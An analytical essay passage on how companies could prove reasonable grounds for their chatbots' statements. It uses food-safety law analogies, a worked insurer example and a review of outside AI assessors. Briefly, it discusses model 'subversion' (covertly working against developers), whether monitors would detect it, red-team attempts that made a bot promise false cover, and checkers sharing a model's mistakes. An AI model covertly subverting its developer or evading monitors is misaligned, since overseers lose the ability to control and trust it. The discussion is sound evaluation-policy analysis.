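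The exemption therefore changes who decides whether an ingredient qualifies, but not how much evidence there should be. A company may decide for itself and start selling the ingredient without telling the FDA, as food companies have been able to do for nearly 70 years, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). At his Senate hearing in January 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the health secretary, complained that the exemption treats any new chemical as "innocent until proven guilty" (JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*).

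Companies can notify the FDA voluntarily. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from August 2026, counts 1,309 notices between 1998 and March 2025. The agency had finished with 1,215 of them. It had no questions about 961, found the evidence insufficient in 23, and stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request. Fewer than 2% ended in a formal rejection, but 19% ended in a withdrawal, and some of those companies may have expected a rejection.

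These figures give little information about the substances that nobody reported. The FDA assumes there are 1,000 to 3,000 of them, and companies with weak evidence had the most reason not to report them. The agency admits that it may not learn of an unsafe substance until the substance has become a public health concern.

A company that launches a shop's chatbot today is in a similar position, because it judges the bot's reliability itself and usually doesn't have to show anyone its evidence.

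#### The state of reform

On 11 August 2026 the FDA published a proposal to make the notices compulsory. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* describes this as a reversal of the FDA's long-standing position. Companies still would not need approval, and could start selling an ingredient before sending the notice and keep selling it during the review. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the FDA would consider a missing notice when choosing which substances to review and whether to act. For ingredients already on the market, a company could file a shorter report without the safety data.

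The consumer group CSPI (2026) calls the proposal an important step but criticises its lack of clear enforcement and the gap it leaves for thousands of chemicals already in food. The second criticism is stronger. A regulator that receives a notice without the safety data learns that an ingredient exists but can't judge the company's reasoning. A public register of company chatbots would have the same weakness if it didn't include test results.

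The comment period runs until 9 December 2026. *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*, from the law firm Manatt, says that a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication and that companies would have another 18 months to comply. *Self-GRAS No More?*, from the law firm AGG, predicts a significant legal challenge.

New York's legislature tried to go further with a bill that would have banned three additives and made companies disclose the ingredients they themselves had judged safe. It passed the state Assembly by 106 votes to 32, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November, according to the Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026).

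### Health claims with and without permission

What a seller may write about a food's benefits depends heavily on where it sells the food. Under a 1994 American law, a company can print "supports immune health" on a bottle of vitamins without prior approval. It must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading, but it doesn't have to submit that evidence. It must tell the FDA about the claim within 30 days of first using it and print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. The law favours the seller even more on safety, because the government has to prove that a supplement is adulterated, whereas the maker of a new additive has to prove that the additive is safe.

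The European Union bans health claims unless the European Commission has authorised them, normally after the EU's food safety agency has assessed the science. Member states sent in about 44,000 claims, which the Commission merged into some 4,600. In 2012 it published a list of 222 that companies could use. One is that vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system, which companies can claim only for foods that contain a minimum amount of the vitamin.

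An American seller can start using a claim at once but has to gather and keep its own evidence. A European seller may wait years for a new claim to be approved, and the 2012 list left about 2,000 plant claims undecided. But once a claim is on the general list, any company whose product meets the conditions can use it without running a study. This helps small firms, which can rely on evidence somebody else paid for.

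Both systems assume that a seller knows its claims in advance, as a chatbot's owner usually doesn't.

### Proving care after a false label

Britain's *Food Safety Act 1990* makes it an offence to sell food with a false description, even if the seller didn't mean to mislead. Under section 21, a seller charged with this offence has a defence if it proves that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. Broadly, precautions are the system a company sets up, and diligence means making sure the system works.

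Nottingham City Council's *Due diligence* notes that nearly all the laws its trading standards officers enforce allow this kind of defence to such offences. Court decisions about pencils and toys therefore indicate what a food company would have to prove. Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases* summarises several cases in which the amount of checking mattered.

| Case | Goods | Checked | Total | Defence |
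|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garrett v Boots* (1980) | Pencils containing too much heavy metal | None | Not given | Failed |
| *Rotherham v Raysun* (1988) | Crayons falsely labelled "poisonless" | 1 packet | 84,000 to 120,000 packets a year | Failed |
| *P&M Supplies v Devon* (1991) | Toys with detachable eyes | 114 inspected, 18 tested | 80,000 | Failed |
| *Bibby-Cheshire v Golden Wonder* (1972) | Underweight bags of crisps | Random checks on the filling machines | 20 million bags a week | Succeeded |

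Boots had told its suppliers about the safety regulations and made compliance a condition of its contracts. The court held that a retailer of its size should also have tested some pencils, although a village shop might not have to. The court accepted that random tests might have missed the problem, but Boots still lost because it hadn't done any. Likewise, an AI company that never tested its bot could not avoid liability by arguing that a test would probably have missed the disputed error.

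In the toy case, the company had to prove that its sample was statistically adequate. Even if all 18 tested toys had passed, the company could not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, that about 15% of the batch, or some 12,000 toys, were dangerous. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%.

The number of tests required hardly depends on the size of the batch. Three hundred tests are about as informative for 80,000 toys as for eight million, if the company picks the toys at random. A chatbot company therefore needs to test enough questions of the relevant kind, not a fixed percentage of all the answers its bot will give.

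Golden Wonder won even though it knew that some bags would be underweight. No machine could fill every bag correctly, and weighing 20 million bags a week was economically impossible, so the company used the best machines available and made random checks that none was consistently underfilling. This is the most encouraging decision for AI companies, because the court accepted a process with a known error rate. But an underweight bag deprives a customer of only a few crisps, and a court would probably expect much more of a company whose errors could poison a child, especially if software could check every answer cheaply.

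A company has no excuse for skipping a very simple test. In *Sherratt v Geralds* (1970), a jeweller relied on its wholesaler's reputation when it sold a "waterproof" watch, which filled with water after an hour in a bowl. The court said the jeweller could have put a watch in a glass of water. Similarly, Aesthetify, the German company whose chatbot invented qualifications for its directors, could have asked the bot whether the directors were specialists.

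### When a supplier's word is enough

Most deployers use models they didn't train, just as most shops sell goods they didn't make. British courts have often rejected general assurances from suppliers. In *Riley v Webb* (1987), a wholesaler had dealt with the same supplier for 15 years, and its order forms required all goods to meet any relevant legal requirements. It lost because it could have asked for a specific statement about those goods or named the regulations in its contract.

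Raysun, the crayon importer, had asked its agents in Hong Kong to report only bad test results. It received none, but that didn't show that anyone had run a test. A deployer would be in the same position if its developer promised to report only serious faults. The deployer should ask what the developer tested, on which version, and with what results.

A certificate can also fail to show that a product meets the legal requirements. In *Balding v Lew Ways* (1995), a toy company had a report showing that its tricycle met the published standard. But the tricycle had a dangerous protrusion and broke the safety regulations, and the company hadn't asked whether the tricycle complied with them. Similarly, a high score on a public benchmark would be weak evidence that a model states a shop's refund terms correctly.

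Some food sellers have less to prove under section 21. A shop that neither prepared nor imported the food can blame someone outside its control if it made reasonable checks, or could reasonably rely on its supplier's checks, and had no reason to suspect a problem. If the food carries somebody else's brand rather than the shop's own, the shop needn't prove that anyone checked it, but must show that it didn't know of the problem and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know.

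A shop's chatbot is more like an own-brand product. It answers in the shop's name, and customers may not know which developer made the underlying model. The shop has usually also added its own instructions and documents, which makes it partly the maker, so it should have to test those additions itself.

The *Food Safety Act 1990* also normally requires an accused who wants to blame somebody else to give the prosecutor whatever information they have about that person at least seven clear days before the hearing. Section 20 lets a court convict the person whose fault caused the offence. An AI law could copy both rules, so that a customer wouldn't lose because the deployer and the developer each blamed the other.

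Courts have been more lenient towards companies whose own staff ignored clear instructions. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a shop ran out of discounted washing powder but left up the poster advertising it, so a customer paid more than the advertised price. Tesco escaped conviction because it had a proper system of supervision, and the store manager who failed to follow it counted as "another person". A company would struggle to use this defence for its bot, because the bot is not a person and anyone who has tested a language model knows that it doesn't always follow its instructions.

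### Proof by process

Food that has been tested in a laboratory can no longer be eaten. In the 1960s Pillsbury, which was making meals for American astronauts, found that it would have to destroy much of its output to be confident that the rest was safe. It helped develop a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which controls how food is made instead of relying on tests of the finished product. EU law now requires most food businesses to have procedures based on HACCP, and British law has kept that requirement.

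A critical control point is a stage where the company can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. A critical limit separates safe from unsafe results at that point. The table applies the method's seven steps to a factory that cooks chicken and to the pharmacy chain's assistant.

| Step | Cooked chicken | Dosage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Bacteria survive in undercooked meat | The assistant gives a child's dose that is too high |
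| Choose control points | The oven | A software check before the answer goes out |
| Set critical limits | 70°C at the centre for two minutes | The maximum single and daily doses on the current leaflet |
| Monitor | Measure the temperature of each batch | Compare each dose with the limits |
| Correct | Cook the batch longer or throw it away, and repair the oven | Block the answer, pass the question to a pharmacist and find the cause |
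| Verify | Check the thermometers and test some chicken for bacteria | Have pharmacists mark a sample of the answers that passed |
| Keep records | Temperatures, failures and repairs | Versions, blocked answers and repairs |

Monitoring shows that today's chicken reached 70°C, while verification shows that the thermometer works and that the plan produces safe chicken. A company that only monitors could record safe temperatures for years with a broken thermometer. Software that compares doses with an out-of-date leaflet would fail in the same way.

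The method works well for chicken because scientists know how heat kills bacteria. Language models have no comparable measurement, since even an answer with very high confidence may be false. The critical limit should therefore come from something outside the model, such as the leaflet. The method also controls only the hazards that somebody has listed. If the chain listed only the daily limit, its software would approve a single 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol, the mistake one model made in the test by Kousar and colleagues. The software might also miss that a parent is already giving the child another medicine with the same ingredient.

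*What is Due Diligence in Food Safety*, published by High Speed Training, which sells food safety courses, says that following and recording such a system can be a business's primary defence under the 1990 Act. The records help only if the business acted on them. If a log shows chicken at 62°C and no corrective action, it is evidence that somebody knew the chicken was undercooked and sold it.

### Why courts have allowed reverse burdens

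The Supreme Court of Canada has explained more fully than most courts why it may sometimes be fair to make an accused prove its innocence, although this appears to conflict with a basic principle of criminal law. Its explanation began with a pollution case, *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), in which it considered regulatory offences, which enforce standards in areas such as food, pollution and advertising. The court rejected two simpler rules. Prosecutors would rarely win if they had to prove intent. If care were no defence, courts would punish people who had done nothing wrong, and the judges saw no evidence that this made anyone more careful. They decided that the prosecutor must prove the prohibited act and the accused can then prove that it took all reasonable care, because normally only the accused would know what it had done to prevent the offence.

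A Canadian travel company charged with five counts of false or misleading advertising, an offence that carried up to five years in prison, challenged this reverse burden of proof. It argued that the rule violated the presumption of innocence, which Canada's constitution has protected since 1982. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the rule by five votes to four in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991).

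*Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, by the Ontario judge Rick Libman, sets out the reasoning 20 years after the decision. Justice Cory argued that people who choose to enter a regulated business accept responsibility for the harm it can do, and that the public depends on regulation for protection. Justice Iacobucci accepted that the rule infringed the presumption of innocence, but considered this justified because the accused held most of the relevant facts. He thought an evidential burden would leave prosecutors having to prove things that only the company knew.

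Chief Justice Lamer disagreed because of the prison term. If the evidence leaves a 45% chance that the company took proper care, the company has failed to prove care on the balance of probabilities, and the court must convict despite substantial doubt about its guilt. Lamer wrote that "sending the innocent to jail is too high a price". He suggested either replacing the full reverse burden with an evidential burden, or keeping it and removing the threat of prison.

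The judges all rejected another part of the law, which denied the defence to an advertiser that had failed to correct its error promptly. Under that condition, an advertiser could have been convicted without having been careless in making the claim. A reasonable-grounds rule should likewise separate the grounds for a statement from the speed of its correction. If a company had good grounds when its bot answered but was slow to warn the customer afterwards, a legislature could penalise the delay separately and still recognise the original grounds.

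The decision has lasted despite the narrow vote. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the Supreme Court had unanimously affirmed it three times, according to openparliament.ca. Libman still thinks that prosecutors who want a prison sentence should have to prove a guilty mind. Canada has since replaced the advertising offence with a choice between criminal prosecution and a civil procedure. The regulator used the civil procedure against Rogers over its dropped-call claims.

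The dissenters' main objection would not apply to a rule that only makes a company pay damages. The majority's reasons apply fairly well to AI companies, which choose to let a bot answer customers and hold the logs and test results. They apply less well to a small deployer, such as a shop that rents a model. The shop knows its own instructions and tests but not how the developer trained the model. It would be unfair to make the shop prove facts about the training, which the developer should have to supply.

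### What carries over to statements

Crayons from one batch share the same ingredients, so a test on some packets is evidence about the rest. The lesson from the sampling cases is that a company must prove its sample was large enough. Because a chatbot's answers are not uniform like a batch of crayons, that lesson applies separately to each important kind of question.

A food company can also hold back a batch until the test results arrive. But customers read a chatbot's answers within seconds, so by the time a pharmacist reviews a sample of them, people may already have acted on the mistakes. Checking every answer before it goes out is therefore more valuable than sampling, wherever there is a reliable record to check against.

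For the most dangerous questions, a company could borrow the European idea of a list of permitted claims. Pharmacists could write and approve 300 answers about doses, and the assistant would choose among them instead of writing its own. A pharmacist would need to check each answer only once, because every customer who received it would see the same wording. The assistant could still pick the wrong answer, but testers can measure how often that happens. If no answer was suitable, the assistant could pass the question to a person. Customers would lose some of the flexibility that makes a chatbot useful, which is reasonable for questions about doses but would make a general assistant almost pointless.

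## A worked evidence file and who should vouch for it

Suppose a health insurer runs its chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. On 13 October, a customer on the Standard plan asks whether it covers injections of her own blood plasma into a bad knee. She adds that her surgeon thinks it does. The bot replies, "Yes, your plan covers this treatment." The plan excludes it. She has the injections and pays the clinic £900. The insurer refuses to reimburse her, and she sues under the reasonable-grounds rule. All the numbers in this example are invented.

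The insurer admits that the answer was false, so it has one claim to prove:

> On 13 October, the insurer knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to believe what its bot told customers about which treatments the Standard plan covered.

The date excludes anything the insurer learned later. "Its bot" means the version in use that day, with the insurer's own instructions and documents. The reference class is answers about cover under the Standard plan, so good results on other plans are weak evidence.

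### Building the file

The insurer begins with calibration results. Its bot answers a question about cover only if its confidence is at least 95%, and otherwise passes the question to staff. In an August test on real customers' questions, the bot gave 2,000 answers, and claims staff checked them against the plan documents. Five of the 500 answers about the Standard plan were wrong, an error rate of 1% (95% interval about 0.4% to 2.3%). The bot's logged confidence in the disputed answer was 97%, so these results apply to it. But most of the August questions were neutral, and this customer clearly hoped for a yes.

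The insurer addressed that gap with an honesty evaluation. It took 300 treatments that the bot had correctly said the plan excluded, and asked about each again as a customer who insisted that the plan would pay. The bot changed its answer to "covered" in six cases, or 2%, so the surgeon's opinion probably didn't cause the false answer. However, if the bot answers a neutral question wrongly, it will probably repeat the mistake under pressure.

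The red-team log comes next. Two claims handlers and a nurse spent four days trying to make the bot promise cover that the plan didn't provide, and succeeded in 28 of 350 attempts. The insurer then added software that looks up each treatment in the plan's list of benefits and blocks a "yes" if the treatment isn't there. A retest with 300 new questions produced no false promises, so the error rate on such questions was probably below 1%. But the testers had used the medical names of treatments. The customer wrote "injections for my knee", and the software matched this to steroid injections, which the plan covers.

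Monitoring fills part of this gap, because it covers customers' own wording and the new software. After the bot went live on 1 September, claims staff marked a random sample of 250 answers about the Standard plan every week. By 13 October they had found 12 errors in 1,500 answers, a rate of 0.8%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 1.4%. The insurer had set a limit of 2% before launch. Nobody had complained about knee injections, but a fault affecting one rare treatment could still escape notice. If one question in 5,000 is about plasma injections, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 1,500 contains none.

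With all four artifacts, the insurer should probably win. It had recent error rates of about 1% for the right plan and subject, and a safeguard against this kind of mistake. It had also limited the harm by letting the bot answer only about treatments that cost less than £1,000. The customer's best reply is that the insurer missed an easy precaution. If the bot had written "Your plan covers steroid injections into the knee", she could have noticed the mix-up.

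### Changing one fact at a time

If the insurer had done all this testing in November, it would lose, even with identical results. The tests might show that the bot had been reliable in October, but not that the insurer knew it then. It would also lose if it had saved its weekly samples on time but marked them only after the customer complained.

An update to the model weakens the evidence more gradually. Suppose the developer replaced the model on 29 September without changing its name, and the insurer didn't repeat its tests. Most of the August evidence is then about a model that customers no longer use. The lookup software still works, and the insurer has two weeks of samples from the new version, with four errors in 500 answers. The error rate is again 0.8%, but the interval now extends to about 2%, the insurer's limit. A court could decide either way. If the update had come on 12 October,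 the insurer would have had almost no evidence about the version that answered.

Suppose instead that the August test had found 60 errors in the 500 answers about the Standard plan, a rate of 12%. With 15 errors in the 1,500 answers about other plans, the overall error rate would still have been only 3.75%. The insurer would lose because, as in *Howard Marine*, its own files contained better evidence than the general figure it relied on. Failing to sort the results by plan would be no excuse, since cover obviously depends on the plan.

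An ignored complaint could also defeat the defence. Suppose another customer with the Standard plan reports on 1 October that the bot promised him the same plasma injections, and nobody investigates. The insurer would probably lose, because it had 12 days before the disputed answer to check one line of the plan. A complaint made only an hour before that answer would matter much less.

Finally, suppose the log shows that the bot answered at 62% confidence because the 95% threshold had failed. The 1% error rate applies only to answers above the threshold, so it doesn't help the insurer. The flat "Yes" also gave no sign of the low confidence. The insurer would have a better case if the bot had written "Your plan may cover this, but check with our claims team before you book".

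| Artifact | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | When it deserves weight | How it can hurt the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration results | How often answers with similar confidence were right | That the disputed answer was right | The test came first and used the same version and kind of question | The log shows low confidence behind a firm answer |
| Honesty evaluation | How often pressure changes the bot's answers | That its neutral answers are right | The bot had its real instructions and little sign that it was a test | The bot gives customers answers that differ from its neutral ones |
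| Red-team log | Which faults testers looked for, what they found and what the company did | How often customers get false answers | It includes unsuccessful attempts, decisions and retests with new questions | The company knew of a serious fault and left it |
| Monitoring | The error rate in use and the response to complaints | That no rare fault remains | The sample was random, the marking was accurate and the limit came first | The company exceeded its limit or ignored a complaint |

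### Linking the evidence to the claim

The insurer still has to explain why these results justify trusting the bot. Engineers in safety-critical industries give this kind of explanation in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The engineers divide a main claim into smaller ones, then give an argument and evidence for each.

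One of the insurer's smaller claims would be that its software blocks false promises of cover. The argument is that the software compares every treatment with the plan's list of benefits, and the evidence is the retest with no errors. Writing out the argument makes its weak point obvious, since it works only if the software correctly identifies the treatment the customer means. If someone had noticed this in August, the testers could have tried everyday descriptions of treatments, and the customer might have received the right answer.

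AI developers have begun to use the method for much larger risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

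OpenAI has since asked Apollo Research to assess four claims about its models, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

- training did not encourage subversion
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
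- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is good evidence only if the monitors would have detected an attempt. The insurer's lack of complaints about knee injections has the same limitation.

A safety case can also end up justifying a decision the company has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The insurer should therefore have someone outside the chatbot team try to refute its argument before launch, and keep that person's objections in the file.

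### What the developer must hand over

The developer's own safety case would not be enough for the insurer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly excludes companies that build products on another company's model. The developer has never seen the Standard plan, so it cannot test whether the bot describes the plan correctly. The insurer cannot find out how the developer trained the model unless the developer discloses it.

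| Subject | What the developer should supply | What only the insurer can test |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The exact version, notice of changes and time to keep using the old one | Whether a new version works with the insurer's instructions and documents |
| Accuracy | Results by subject, with the numbers of questions and errors | Whether answers about its own plans are right |
| Confidence | A confidence figure for each answer, or a way to calculate one | Whether those figures are calibrated on its customers' questions |
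| Known faults | Faults from its own tests and from other deployers' reports | Whether the same faults appear in its bot |

The insurer should put the developer's duties in the contract before launch, while it can still choose another supplier. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that American regulators will probably expect evidence about both a model's testing and its training. A deployer cannot supply the training evidence on its own. If the developer refuses to provide it, the insurer can still test the bot's answers thoroughly, and under a fair rule that should usually be enough.

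European law already divides some duties this way. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits and override its output. Article 26 makes the deployer assign this oversight to trained staff with enough authority. These duties are not in force yet, and they would probably never apply to this bot, because the Act's high-risk list includes setting health insurance prices but not answering questions about cover.

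The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, may help some claimants get evidence. It includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it covers injuries and damage to property or data, so it would not help a customer whose only loss was £900. A separate directive on AI liability would have dealt with problems of evidence in civil claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

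#### Checkers that share the bot's mistakes

The insurer may want a second model to mark the bot's answers. If both run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes. Bauer's formula for the chance of establishing that an AI system has failed gives an idea of the problem:

chance of detection = base chance × (1 − sharing × common errors)

Here "sharing" runs from zero for an independent checker to one for a checker built on the same model, and "common errors" is the proportion of errors that the bot and the checker would both make. Suppose an independent checker would catch 90% of the bot's errors. If the insurer uses the same model for both jobs and half of the errors are common, the checker catches only 45% (0.9 × 0.5). Bauer's formula comes from a theoretical model, not measurements, but the insurer can measure the effect by having staff mark some of the answers the checker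 marked.

The lookup software largely avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules to a list, but people don't always avoid it. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The insurer's claims staff should therefore decide whether the plan covers a treatment before they see what the bot said.

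### Selective reporting

A court also needs to know which tests the insurer left out. Suppose the bot's true error rate is 2% and the insurer runs four tests of 500 questions each. The bot will make ten errors per test on average, but in the test with the fewest errors it will typically make about seven, a rate of 1.4%. If the insurer shows the court only that test, every number in the file will be accurate, but the bot will look more reliable than it is.

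A company can also choose public wording that is defensible but omits most of its doubt, as Anthropic did in an August 2026 report on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

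The difference mattered because the speed of research was relevant to one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with the same material can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the company did.

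Registering tests in advance makes it harder to select only favorable results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish new clinical trials unless researchers registered them publicly before enrolling patients, so even a disappointing trial leaves a public record. No similar public register is known for tests of company chatbots. The insurer could create its own record by giving a third party a dated plan stating the number of questions, the subjects, the pass mark and the marking rules. It could keep the questions private and deposit a digital fingerprint of the list to prove later that nobody had changed it.

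Registration wouldn't stop an insurer from running private trials first and registering only a test it expected the bot to pass. The model's usage logs would help, since they record how many times the insurer tested the bot and when.

### Experts in court

A judge may not be able to tell whether 500 questions were enough or whether a model update mattered. In the Walters case, only OpenAI's expert explained such things, and nobody contradicted him. An expert in the insurer's case should have to work from the raw answers and logs, so that the customer's side can check the calculations. English courts can also appoint one expert for both sides, whose duty is to the court, not to whoever pays.

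There may be few suitable experts to appoint. Williams, who examined the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI, found that they repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that don't exist. Where evidence is missing, the rules require training, checklists and human review instead. The court system's approval of an AI tool means only that it is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular legal task. At least one judge has already improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute. A judge who tested the insurer's bot this way might well be testing a later version than the one that answered the customer.

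Cost is the other obstacle, since it makes little sense for either side to hire an expert in a dispute over £900. An audit that many courts could use would be cheaper per dispute. If the audit cost £30,000 a year and the bot answered 300,000 questions about cover in that year, it would add 10p to the cost of each answer.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation". An assessor can do this only if the company lets it see unfavourable evidence and publish unfavourable conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to new terms on such access and publication in late 2026. The assessments concern whether models might escape control or speed up AI research, not whether they give customers false information, but the terms would matter just as much for the insurer's file.

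Anthropic's older terms allowed the company to veto a review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, using only the company's own report, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company also says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

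OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, so the terms vary.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and its assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" access for six people | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
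| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Explaining the gaps | METR can say that Anthropic redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

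Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises METR's freedom from a veto. That freedom is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers progress faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

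Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The uncut report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

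Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

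Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That distinction seems fair. A company benefits from help finding faults, but a court should give more weight to an assessor whose job is to report them.

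A court can also avoid the worst effects of redaction. Judges regularly examine trade secrets under confidentiality orders, so a company that relies on an assessor's favourable verdict can show the court the whole report without publishing it. If the insurer offers only a redacted version, the judge should ask for the rest and give the insurer no credit for any evidence it still withholds. Engineers whose remarks an assessor could not publish can testify and answer the customer's questions.

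### Auditing standards

Several standards could help decide who may audit an AI company and how, but none specifies how accurate a chatbot must be. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for assessors' minimum operating conditions. A court could use such a description to learn how freely an assessor had worked, but not to judge whether the tests were any good.

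ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is one of the standards that inform OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A company can get a certificate showing that it follows the standard. The certificate would show that the insurer had set policies, assigned responsibilities and assessed risks, but not how often the bot is wrong about knee injections. It would therefore be weaker evidence than the 1,500 marked answers.

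California went further in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls them the first American standards for independent AI audits. One provides for independent verification organisations, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) says can assess AI systems and models. The other creates a register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers.

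Those are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. No state law is known to require reasonable grounds for a chatbot's statements, so a registered auditor might never check those grounds. OpenAI supported the laws, but a software trade association opposed them because national and international standards are still developing, and it warned of conflicting rules.

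Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits of the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about that risk, and there are no settled methods for measuring it, so an auditor has little to verify. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

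The objection is much weaker for the insurer's bot. "The Standard plan covers this treatment" is a clear claim, and the plan document usually settles whether it is true. Two auditors could mark the same 500 answers separately and compare their results. They would still need a standard for how many questions to ask about each plan, how to choose them, and what error rate is acceptable when a wrong answer could cost a customer £900.
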